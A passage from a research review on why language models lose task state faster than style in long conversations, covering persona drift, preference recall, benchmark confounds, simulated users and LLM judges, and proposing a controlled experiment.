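There is also a theoretical reason why models struggle to follow a long series of changes in a single pass. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most large language models, runs each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but not back down.

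Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* why a model can lose track of a changing situation. Each new state depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute it in a higher layer, and after enough changes it runs out of layers. But when the model writes the current state as text, that text enters at the bottom layer, and all the layers are available again.

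Models can sometimes take a shortcut. If someone shuffles five cups eight times, a model can combine the shuffles into four pairs, then two groups of four, and finally one overall rearrangement. This takes three rounds instead of the eight needed to follow the shuffles one at a time, and about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ shuffles. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on this kind of problem and examined their internal activations. The models had learned a version of this shortcut and showed no sign of following the shuffles one by one.

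Even with the shortcut, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem of this kind at every length without writing intermediate steps, assuming the standard conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the example of working out the position on a chessboard from a list of moves. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that writing steps helps if the model writes enough. If the number of intermediate tokens grows in proportion to the input length, a slightly modified transformer can follow any system that has a fixed set of possible states. With only about $\log n$ tokens for an input of length $n$, it gains very little. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on writing can in principle carry out any computation.

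These proofs show what some transformer could do with ideal settings, but a real model may not learn to do it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on program execution records that showed the current state only occasionally. The further apart those states were, the faster the model lost track of the state.

The theory explains less about the experiments in this section than it might seem to. The running total, the counter and the MD5 numbers all appear in the history after each step, so the model never has to follow a long series of changes in one pass. Adding a list of numbers isn't one of the problems the theory says are hard, because a transformer could in principle add them all at once. Yet DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add the numbers for more than six words in one turn without writing anything down. That failure comes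 from what the models had learned, not from the limit on depth.

The theory is more relevant when nobody has written down the current state, as in the Edinburgh booking, where "a week later" changes the dates but nobody states the new ones. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what models do in such cases in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Each of their texts describes the objects in seven boxes, then describes some being added, removed or moved, and ends with a question about what is in one box. They trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the internal activations of CodeLlama-13B, an older model.

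Just before the model answered, the classifiers were nearly 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box in question, compared with 50% for guessing. But they were less than 30% accurate at identifying which box each mentioned object was in, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model apparently collected what it needed after reading the question, rather than keeping an up-to-date record of all the boxes as it read. This is much like the "append, select, deploy" pattern that Dokme and Heck describe.

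A model that collects everything at the end can make mistakes when the order of events matters. Tang and colleagues found that when an object was removed from a box, the model marked it as something not to mention, whichever box the question was about. They used this to predict several kinds of mistake, and the model made them. Newer models may well handle removals differently.

Writing the state down doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The faster version, which chose no number, replied that the number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and then higher than 70. The thinking version chose 42 and wrote it in its reasoning, but still replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

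## Why would style hold, and when does it fade?

Long histories, misleading earlier replies and accumulated small errors can make a model lose track of a task, but they could also damage its style, so they don't by themselves explain why style would hold better. Models may copy the style of their earlier replies. Mistakes in style may also do less lasting damage than mistakes in the task, or the style that survives may be the model's default. All of these could be true at once, and apparently no study has tested them against each other.

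### Copying earlier replies

When a model follows a request for short, bulleted replies, each reply becomes another example of that style. By the tenth turn the history contains nine examples, and language models are good at continuing patterns.

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies *conversational inertia*. They studied agents in eight environments, including mazes and online shopping. When a small model wrote a reply, each token gave extra attention to tokens in about the same position in earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the share of attention going to earlier replies rose, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about the same.

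A model that used its earlier replies as templates would probably show this pattern, since it would copy their layout and phrasing as well as their content. But attention alone doesn't prove that the model was copying, and Wan and colleagues didn't measure style. They did find that a long history can lower a model's scores. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 out of 100 with the full history and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. GPT-4o-mini's average rose only from 64.6 to 66.0, and it did better with the full history in two of the eight environments.

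Copying also preserves outdated content. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at conversations in which the user either added details one at a time or corrected wrong ones. In one example, a user in a hurry changes the budget for a journey. The model sticks to its earlier plan of hailing a ride and suggests looking for a carpool, which the user doesn't have time to do.

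The researchers had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the reply before it. The two usually had very similar structure and reasoning. They were about equally similar whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the models apparently didn't copy good replies any more than bad ones.

GPT-4o also attributed 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers to earlier replies. That share is probably too high, because a judge reading a failed conversation can easily find an earlier reply that resembles the failure, even if the model would have failed without it. When Li, Li and colleagues removed the earlier replies from sharded conversations, the models on average recovered well under half of the performance they had lost, though the models and tasks were different.

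In the Edinburgh booking, copying would preserve both the bullets and the old date of 12 March. The user still wants the bullets but not the old date, so the copying looks like good style for the bullets and a lost task for the date. This is an inference, because these studies measured copied actions and reasoning rather than copied tone.

There is also evidence that copying can't sustain a style by itself. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) used the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer puts before the first message, to give Llama-3-8B a style such as pessimism. The model's context window held only 8,192 tokens, and the software deleted the oldest text whenever the window was full. The style held until about turn 36, when the software deleted the system prompt and adherence fell straight to 0%.

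The window must still have contained many pessimistic replies at that point. If those examples were enough to maintain the style, it should have faded slowly or not at all. The test used one small, old model and was meant to show the advantages of a different method, and cutting off the start of the input may have disturbed the model in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the style depended mainly on the instruction.

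### A slip in style may affect only one reply

A reader can usually judge a reply's tone without seeing the rest of the conversation. But whether the reply moves the task forward depends on what came before, so an earlier mistake can make a new reply wrong.

A model's task performance can look much worse than its style even if it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose it makes a style mistake in 5% of its replies and a task mistake in another 5%, and these rates stay constant. If each style mistake affects only one reply, 95% of the replies at turn 10 will still have the right style. If task mistakes carry over, as they did with the counter in Serval's experiment, the task will still be correct at turn 10 in only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of conversations.

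This explanation applies less well to *CoReflect*, whose judge graded style over the whole conversation, so one slip could lower the score. It also conflicts somewhat with the idea that models copy their own earlier replies. If they do, a slip in style, such as one long, rambling reply, becomes an example for the next reply and carries over too.

*PersonaLens* shows that, as expected, task completion dropped more than personalisation when tasks were combined, and not just for Claude 3 Sonnet. Across the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the average completion rate fell from 92% on simple tasks to 77% on combined ones, while average personalisation fell only from 2.14 to 2.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Completion fell in every model, and personalisation fell in all but Llama 3.1 70B, where it rose from 2.21 to 2.22.

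But personalisation was already poor on the simple tasks, so it didn't have far to fall. When Claude 3 Sonnet also received summaries of the user's past interactions, it personalised its replies better and then lost more:

| What Claude 3 Sonnet received | Personalisation, simple tasks | Personalisation, combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user in advance | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| Summaries of past interactions | 2.59 | 2.32 |

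Some of the apparent stability may therefore come from models that adapted little to the user from the start. The size of the gain also suggests that personalisation depends on information about the user, which makes it more like task state than tone. Adding only the user's age, gender and similar details raised the score on simple tasks to just 2.16.

### The style may be the model's own

Training chat models to behave like a helpful assistant gives them a default manner. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links that manner to a particular direction in a model's internal activations. In the booking, the user asked for short, friendly replies with bullet points. Many assistants write much like that anyway, so a model that had forgotten the request could still appear to follow it.

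The same could be true of the high style scores in *CoReflect*. Some of the fictional users probably wanted replies much like the model's default ones, so a model would score well with them without adapting. Comparing its replies with ones written without information about the user would show how much this raises the scores.

The default manner can also change. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, cut them off at various points and then asked models unrelated questions. When asked about its favourite programming language in a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after a coding session it might choose Python and explain why. A judge scored how well each reply kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler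 of the same length.

On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than after the filler. The gap varied widely among the newer models that the researchers added in September 2026, from close to zero for GPT-6 to 1.2 points for Claude Opus 5, with Fable 5.1 in between.

The shift may have come from the models picking up the direct manner of the coding transcripts, which would fit the idea that they imitate recent replies, even ones another model wrote. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since the shift was already there a tenth of the way through the sessions and got slightly smaller afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, but filler didn't.

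These scores depend heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, five judges disagreed about whether Claude Sonnet 5 had moved away from the assistant manner or towards it. Tests without a judge also found changes, at least in older models. When asked for a single command with no introduction, four Claude models broke that format more often after the coding session than after the filler. Several models from other companies gave much longer replies, at least ten times as long in the most extreme cases. Newer models mostly kept to strict formats.

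### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

A style far from the default is a better test of whether models can keep to what someone asked for. Researchers have studied this mostly by assigning models a character, or persona, and watching for *persona drift*, a gradual move away from it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts that Kenneth Li and colleagues found clear drift in 2024 when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself for eight rounds. They suggested that this happened because the original instruction receives less attention as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes later studies with similar results, including one in which models gradually went back to their default replies.

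When two models talk to each other, each can cause the other to drift, so those early results don't isolate the effect of length. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by writing or selecting all the user's messages in advance. They tested seven models, from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. They also tested each model without a character.

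Every conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In half of them, the user interviewed the character, asking, for example, what its favourite book was. In the other half, the user asked for everyday help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut the histories at ten points, from no history to the full conversation, and asked the same set of test questions after each one. They also graded the replies within the conversations for style, staying in character and knowledge of the character's background.

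| | In or after interviews | In or after everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, style and staying in character | Clearly lower only in the last rounds | Clearly lower from round 7, with no recovery |
| Answers to questions about the character | Got worse | Got worse |
| Answers to general instructions | Improved towards the level without a character | Improved, then partly fell back |
| Following exact constraints (IFBench) | No consistent trend | Average fell, but mostly not clearly different from the start |
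| Refusing harmful requests | More often | More often |

As the models lost the character, their replies became more like the ones they gave without a character, rather than erratic. Models playing Gaston, the boastful villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, used words like "Magnificent" at first, but phrases like "As an AI" became more common as the conversations went on. By the end, the researchers' software found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished replies with a character from replies without one. Larger models lost less of the character but still lost some. Running out of room in the context window can't explain this, because even the longest conversations never filled it and, for most models, took up less than half of it.

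This is the strongest evidence against the idea that style generally holds. The models followed general instructions better while their style got worse, which seems to reverse the usual pattern. But those instructions, such as converting a number to binary, didn't depend on anything in the conversation, so the results don't show that task state holds.

The improvement on general instructions is also uncertain. The judge chose the better of two answers, and it agreed with a human rater only 58% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. IFBench is more reliable because a program checks whether the reply meets constraints, such as using at least four different conjunctions. Scores on it mostly stayed close to where they started. The judge was more reliable when grading style and character, where 94% of its grades were within one point of the human's on a five-point scale.

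Everyday requests may have done more damage because they invite an ordinary, helpful answer. A model can give a recipe, for example, without playing a vampire. Interview questions bring out the character every time, which also fills the history with good examples to copy. But if those examples were the main protection, the models should have answered questions about the character clearly better after interviews than after everyday requests. The difference wasn't significant, though it favored interviews in the longest conversations. The current request may therefore matter more than the examples in the history, which would also explain why models in Myung's tests broke a five-sentence limit when the user asked about the Byzantine Empire.

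Speech models can lose a requested style as well. *Style Amnesia* (2025) tested such models on 100 topics and found that they couldn't consistently keep to one speaking style, even though what they said stayed reasonably coherent. Staying coherent is much easier than completing a task, but the result again shows that an instructed style can fade first.

### Why a model forgets that you don't like jazz

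Personalisation also includes preferences unrelated to tone. A user might say early on that they don't like jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built PrefEval, a test with 1,000 such preferences, each matched with a question to which a generic answer would probably go against the preference. Unrelated conversations between real users and chatbots separate each preference from its question.

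Six models, all now old, respected the preference in 62% to 80% of cases when the question came almost immediately after it. The rate was 18% to 32% with about five turns in between, and 10% to 17% with ten. The models did even worse when the user only hinted at the preference, for example by rejecting one of several suggestions.

The researchers also tested stronger models on questions about restaurants for travellers, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. The reminder didn't repeat those preferences.

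| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

At ten turns, all four models could find the preference when reminded to look for it. They failed mainly because they didn't treat it as relevant. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, a reminder often wasn't enough, so finding or using the preference had become harder too.

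The low percentages don't mean that users would see this many failures, because most everyday questions don't conflict with something the user said earlier. The drop is smaller when a question points more directly to the information given earlier. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) described a person, pet or object to 23 models that can read images, then asked questions that named it. Average accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.9% after ten unrelated turns.

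It is harder to explain why, in PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the user's first preference more often when the user went on to state other, unrelated ones. Both Claude 3 models tested also followed the user's current preference more often when it contradicted an earlier one than when it was the only one. Zhao, Hong and colleagues suspect that stating more preferences makes a model attend more to all of them. The result for contradictory preferences contrasts with Dokme and Heck's experiments, where old values caused many of the mistakes, but it comes from only five topics.

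### Which kinds of style behave like task state?

The studies seem to disagree partly because they use "style" and "personalisation" for things that a model has to get from different places.

| | Where the model can get it | What usually happens | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default style | Its training | Mostly holds, but some models shift after coding sessions | Style |
| Style visible in recent replies | Any recent reply, plus the original instruction | Probably holds until a request pulls against it | Style |
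| Assigned persona | The opening instruction, and recent replies while they stay in character | Fades towards the default | Style at first, then task state |
| Preference stated once, long ago | One old message | Often has no effect unless something reminds the model | Task state |

*CoReflect* probably measured mainly the models' default style and style visible in recent replies, since its conversations were short and models could keep adapting to how the user wrote. *Persistent Personas?* measured a style that went against the models' training and that they had to maintain for 100 rounds. Like the number of travellers in the booking, PrefEval's preferences are facts that the model has to recall when they become relevant.

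A persona falls between style and task state. The model can maintain it by copying from earlier replies as long as those replies stay in character. Once they start to sound like an ordinary assistant, copying them weakens the persona further, and the model has to rely on an instruction that may be tens of thousands of tokens away.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that models maintain a style by copying their recent replies. Wan and colleagues showed that models attend to their earlier replies, but in Xu and Sheng's test the style disappeared as soon as the instruction was removed, even though the history still contained plenty of examples. A better test would use a current model and a style far from its default, then remove either the instruction or the earlier replies while keeping the conversation the same length. If the style survived without the instruction but not without the replies,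 copying would be a much more convincing explanation.

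## How can a benchmark isolate the effect of length?

Measuring the effect of length requires conversations that differ in length and as little else as possible. Sorting finished conversations into short and long ones is the easiest method, but it doesn't keep other differences to a minimum. Testing whether models keep a style by copying their own replies requires a different set of conversations, which vary in content but have the same length.

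### Why sorting finished conversations misleads

Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, however long the conversation is. Hard tasks usually take more messages, so most short conversations are about easy tasks and most long ones are about hard tasks.

| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Share with easy tasks (90% success) | 80% | 20% |
| Share with hard tasks (50% success) | 20% | 80% |
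| Overall success | 82% | 58% |

Success falls by 24 points, although length has no effect. Suppose the model also keeps to the user's style in 90% of conversations, whether the task is easy or hard. A chart sorted by length would then show style holding steady while task success falls. Li and colleagues may have seen this in *CoReflect*, where the planner gave bigger tasks more turns.

This has already misled people about coding agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the test. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks. When they compared runs on the same task, the usual link between length and failure reversed, and successful runs tended to be longer.

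The reversal doesn't show that longer runs are better. Comparing runs on the same task meant comparing different agents, and the better agents may have spent more steps checking their work. Even repeated runs of one agent on one task wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because getting stuck also makes a run longer. To isolate it, the researcher has to set the length rather than observe it afterwards.

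### The stopping problem

The rule for ending a conversation can also create a false effect of length. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the right answer at every turn, and the conversation ends at the first right answer or after five turns. Out of 1,000 conversations, about 760 end within four turns, all successfully. The other 240 reach the fifth turn, where only 30% succeed. Performance therefore appears to fall in longer conversations, even though the model was equally good at every turn.

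Laban and Hayashi used a rule like this in their sharded conversations. The rule doesn't undermine their main comparison, which includes every conversation regardless of length, but sorting the sharded conversations by number of turns would be a mistake.

The rule for ending a run can affect how run length relates to failure. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of four sets of tasks. The exception was a set where the software ended a run as soon as the model did anything other than use a tool.

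In *EmoHarbor* (2026), a test of emotional support, simulated users often left early when the support was poor, so the long conversations were the ones that had gone well. This may have hidden a steeper decline in one model, whose scores fell only slightly as the conversations went on.

*One Battle After Another* (2025) let conversations run for up to 50 turns, but ended them early if the simulated user lost patience. With the best models, half the conversations had ended this way by about turn 15. A constant 4.5% chance of ending at each turn would produce the same result, so this result alone doesn't show that the models got worse as conversations got longer.

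A benchmark can better isolate the effect of length by fixing the number of turns in advance, continuing each conversation whether the model succeeds or fails, and grading every conversation at the same points.

### What each controlled design holds fixed

Researchers have several ways of setting the length themselves, but each one changes something else too.

| Design | What stays the same | What else changes |
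|---|---|---|
| One task cut into two to eight pieces | The task and the total information | How much the model has to guess early on, and how many of its guesses stay in the history |
| One test question after histories of different length | The question and its answer | The topics and examples in the history |
| Earlier replies replaced at equal length | The user's messages and the length | How natural the history is, and how easy it is to ignore |
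| One kind of step repeated many times | The instructions for each step | How much the model has to remember, and from how far back |
| Irrelevant turns inserted into a task | The task and its steps | The distance between facts and their use, and the number of topic changes |
| One request in a growing collection of files or messages | The wording of the request | Often, the number of items to process |

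Splitting a task across several messages measures the total effect of explaining it gradually, but doesn't isolate the effect of length. The pieces should also come in a logical order, and single-message scores must be high enough for a drop to show. Liu and colleagues left out the two writing tasks because models often scored near the bottom on them even with a single message.

Asking the same question after different histories requires few conversations, because researchers can reuse each history for every question. Luz de Araujo and colleagues needed only 36 long conversations per model for their persona tests. These included a second version of each conversation with the user's messages reordered, so that the results depended less on which topics came early. This method would measure task state only if the final question were about the conversation itself.

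The choice of filler can determine whether a model does better or worse as a conversation gets longer. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either alone or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were procedural confirmations, talk about the same subject, talk about made-up things, or hints towards the wrong answer. With procedural confirmations, all three models gave more right answers relative to wrong ones as the conversation got longer. The only clear decline was in Qwen2.5-7B with misleading hints.

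Even that decline isn't due to length alone, because longer conversations contained more misleading hints. Phi-4-mini's improvement in reliability may also come partly from answering fewer questions, since models could answer "I don't know" and it did so more often in longer conversations.

Inserting irrelevant turns into a task comes closest to what people mean by a longer conversation, but it also moves the user's requirements further from the question that depends on them. Putting all the irrelevant turns before the task would lengthen the history without increasing that distance. However, it would make the test of style unfair, because the model would have written many replies in its default style before the user asked for a different one.

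The repeated-step design has a similar problem with distance, since only a long run can require the model to use information from hundreds of steps back. Including steps that rely on recent information throughout the run, as Serval did in the ledger test, helps to show whether the model's performance declines as the run gets longer or the later steps are just harder.

### Why turns alone are a weak measure

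*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested speech models on 452 recorded conversations of three to eight turns. Every model received the same history, which people had checked for errors, and graders scored only its reply to the last message. It found no meaningful relationship between the number of turns and the score.

On tests of whether a model contradicts itself, the average pass rate was lower when the user had spoken for longer, at 33.3% for up to a minute of speech and 20.0% for three to five minutes. A turn can be one word or a long story, so two conversations with six turns each may differ greatly in how much the model has to keep track of.

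The absence of an effect of turns is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. First, the checked history contained none of the model's own mistakes, which removed one of the main ways long conversations go wrong. Second, the history could help the model. Scores for following standing instructions held steady or rose with longer audio, and Gosai and colleagues suggest that earlier replies served as examples of what to do.

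The other reason is how the researchers made the conversations. Each contributor talked to a model until it failed, and the conversation ended there. Three-turn and eight-turn conversations therefore both end with a question that a model failed. This may have made short and long conversations about equally hard, hiding any effect of the number of turns. The researchers didn't assign the amount of speech either, so longer recordings may have contained harder requests. The drop with more speech is a reason to measure more than turns, but it doesn't prove that longer audio caused the failures.

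Other benchmarks have also reported no effect of length. In *ComplexIF* (2026), the success rate rose by 0.53 points per additional turn between 4 and 10 turns, with a standard error of 0.46. The true change across that range could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so a large decline due to length is unlikely unless easier tasks in the longer conversations hid it. *AttuneBench* (2026) found no reliable difference between short and long conversations, but only 38 of its 200 conversations had more than six turns, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

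A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that nothing changed. Serval acknowledges this mistake in one of its planned criteria, which counted a remedy as successful if errors didn't rise significantly during a run. That criterion is easier to meet with less data. Reporting the range of effects consistent with the data avoids the problem.

### Benchmarks that make the context grow

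Newer agent benchmarks control the amount of material directly. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives models requests such as finding all of a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, then listing them in a spreadsheet. The request stays the same while the material grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Scripts measure the material in advance by collecting everything an agent would need to read, so the measured length doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

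Each size has 15 tasks in five versions. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96.0% at the smallest size to 34.0% at 128,000 tokens and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2 started lower, at 72.0%, but still succeeded 21.3% of the time at the largest size.

These results don't isolate length as well as Zeng and colleagues suggest. A course website with more courses usually has more exams, so the agent has more to find and enter, and more chances to make a mistake. Claude's context window also held only 200,000 tokens at the time, so the material didn't all fit at the largest size. The software that creates the tasks can add distracting text as well as courses, so a better test of length would add only distracting text and keep the number of exams constant.

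*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) controls length and difficulty separately. Adding hidden slots makes a task longer, and adding decoys makes it harder. Scores across 13 models fell as either number increased. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) measures the length of a web task by the minimum number of steps it requires instead of the number an agent takes, so a confused agent's extra steps don't count. However, a task that requires more steps may still be harder in other ways.

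### What to record

A benchmark should report the number of turns, tokens and dependent steps, because each can have a separate effect. Other records help show what went wrong and when.

The final answer doesn't show whether the model lost track of a detail, such as a date, at turn 4 or turn 14. Asking for the current task state during the conversation can help show when this happened, but the model then writes the state down, which may help it later. A benchmark can avoid this by copying the conversation at that point, asking the question in the copy, and continuing the original without it.

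**A benchmark should grade each kind of mistake separately.** Serval's first grading program gave each reply only one label, so when a reply had both a wrong counter and a wrong sum, it recorded only the counter error. Serval had to regrade every reply after reviewers pointed this out.

A benchmark should measure the error rate at each step as well as overall success, because overall success can fall as tasks get longer even if the error rate stays constant. The two measures can also rank models differently. In *AgentProcessBench*, the model with the lowest overall success had relatively high accuracy at individual steps.

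To see whether mistakes follow mistakes, *ThReadMed-QA* compares how often a model is wrong after a wrong answer and after a right one. This is useful, but differences in difficulty between conversations can also distort the comparison. Suppose half the conversations are easy, with a 10% error rate at every turn, and half are hard, with a 50% error rate. Even if no mistake causes another, the model will be wrong 43% of the time after a wrong answer and only 24% after a right one, because most wrong answers come from hard conversations. Replacing one answer and rerunning the rest of the conversation is a more reliable test.

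Researchers should run each task several times and report the spread of the results as well as the average. Repeated runs can't make up for having too few tasks, however. *Found in Conversation* (2026) ran each instruction ten times, producing about 1,000 conversations per condition, but lists as a limitation that these came from only about 100 instructions per task.

The task and style scores also need to start at about the same level. Suppose task success drops from 60% to 50% while style adherence drops from 95% to 90%. The task score lost twice as many points, but style failures doubled while task failures rose by only a quarter. Whether the task score fell "faster" depends on which of these measures is used. If both scores start at about 90%, the one that loses more points also has the larger proportional rise in failures.

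### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Few research teams can afford thousands of long conversations with real people, so most use a model to play the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries on customer service tasks. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users also made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. If a benchmark's longer conversations contain its harder tasks, this bias would exaggerate how much performance drops with length.

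*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. The same task may therefore take a different number of turns with a real person, and the model may get more or less help recovering from its mistakes.

Mistakes by the simulated user can also accumulate. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that their simulation software made errors in fewer than 5% of them, and that these errors hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%. That seems acceptable on average, but a simulator that makes a mistake in 1% of turns will make at least one mistake in about 2% of two-turn conversations and 27% of 32-turn ones.

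Existing checks on simulated users may miss some problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tried three such checks on a simulated user designed to give one agent better feedback. None detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

Writing the user's messages in advance avoids some of these problems, but a prepared reply like "yes" or "that one" makes no sense if the agent has asked a different question than expected, as *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out. Full statements, such as "I want to travel on 19 March", are much less likely to have this problem.

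### Can a model judge a long conversation?

A judge that reads whole transcripts may lose track of long ones, just as the model it is grading does. It would then probably miss more task mistakes than style mistakes, because most style mistakes are visible in a single reply. The benchmark would therefore understate the decline in task performance.

Agreement with people should therefore be measured separately at each length. Li and colleagues reported it only for all lengths together. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), a test of persuasion, avoids comparing different conversations by having a judge score the first one to six turns of the same ones. However, its comparison with real people used 50 conversations averaging only three turns. Scores with real and simulated people correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, which is weak support for using simulations alone.

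Researchers could also test the judge by planting mistakes. They could change one date in a correct reply, place the reply in transcripts of different lengths and count how often the judge flags the error. If it flags 90% of the errors in short transcripts and 60% in long ones, its scores can't be compared across lengths.

Measures of agreement can also mislead when nearly all the scores are high. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a judge and human raters gave exactly the same score to 86.7% of one system's conversations, but their kappa was only 0.19, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high when almost everything gets top marks. Style scores are often near the top of the scale, so the rate of exact agreement is worth reporting alongside kappa.

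Judges may also favour models related to them. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3.2 as the simulated person, the judge and one of the ten models tested. It came eighth for persuasion, so any favouritism didn't put it near the top, but there could still be a smaller bias. Gosai and colleagues didn't let the tested models judge, and asked the judge specific yes-or-no questions about the last reply. Their judge, o4-mini, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.87, but it came from the same company as several of the tested models. An ordinary program is better than any judge for checking dates, prices and sentence counts.

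### A test of whether the task falls faster than style

A better test could use 200 bookings like the trip to Edinburgh. The user states the task and the style in the first message, changes the booking several times and finally asks for a summary. Each booking appears in four conditions:

| Condition | Turns | Tokens | Changes to the booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8 | 4,000 | 6 |
| Longer messages | 8 | 16,000 | 6 |
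| More turns | 32 | 16,000 | 6 |
| More steps | 32 | 16,000 | 12 |

The first three conditions have the same changes and the same correct summary. The longer messages contain irrelevant remarks, and the additional turns contain unrelated questions spread evenly through the conversation. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of tokens, the second and third the effect of turns, and the last two the effect of dependent steps.

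A program checks four facts in the summary, such as the dates and the price. It also checks four style rules that differ from the model's usual style, such as writing exactly five sentences without a list. The model passes on the task if all four facts are right and on style if it follows all four rules. A pilot study should adjust the facts and rules until models pass each about 90% of the time in the short condition. People should also read a sample of conversations at each length to check that the prepared messages make sense.

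Each condition has two versions. In one, the history contains the model's own replies, including any mistakes. In the other, it contains prepared replies with no factual or stylistic mistakes. The difference in performance shows how much harm the model's own earlier replies do.

The main result is the difference between the two declines. If $T$ is the pass rate for the task and $S$ is the pass rate for style, then

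$$D = (T_{\text{short}} - T_{\text{long}}) - (S_{\text{short}} - S_{\text{long}})$$

where "long" means the condition with more turns. If the task falls from 90% to 70% and style from 90% to 80%, $D$ is 10 points. In statistical terms, $D$ is the interaction between length and the kind of score.

With five runs of each booking, a test with these pass rates would estimate $D$ to within about 5 points. This assumes that task and style mistakes occur independently, and that the true difference varies between bookings with a standard deviation of 20 points. Using 100 bookings with ten runs each would take the same number of runs but estimate $D$ to within about 6 points. The uncertainty should be calculated by resampling whole bookings, because runs of the same booking resemble each other.

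The full test needs 8,000 conversations per model. Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 for about $5,000, though theirs were mostly shorter and used older models. The test should include several current models from different companies, and researchers should choose the main comparison before anyone sees the results.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| $D$ is clearly above zero, even with prepared replies | A longer conversation harms the task more than style, even without earlier mistakes |
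| $D$ is clearly above zero only with the model's own replies | The model's earlier replies cause most of the difference |
| The task falls further than style only when there are more changes | Dependent steps matter more than conversation length |
| The plausible range for $D$ lies between −10 and 10 | Any difference is smaller than 10 points |
| $D$ is clearly below zero | Style falls faster |

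Either of the first two results would confirm that task progress falls faster than style as a conversation gets longer, at least for this kind of task. "Clearly" means the whole 95% confidence interval lies on one side of zero.

Another version could test whether the important difference is between copying and assembling information, rather than between style and task. The user would change a style rule several times but leave the booking unchanged, and every reply would restate the booking in full. If copying versus assembling is what matters, the model should lose track of the style faster than the task.

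## What helps a model keep its place?

Some remedies change only what the user writes, while others change the conversation history, the model's training, or what the software stores outside the conversation. Trying these remedies also tests the proposed causes. For example, if scattered requirements were the whole problem, repeating them would solve it.

### Repeating the requirements

Repetition helped older models but didn't solve the problem. In 2025, Laban and Hayashi tested two kinds of repetition in sharded conversations. The simulated user either restated all the pieces in an extra final message or repeated everything said so far in each new message.

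| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| Several turns | 59.1% | 50.4% |
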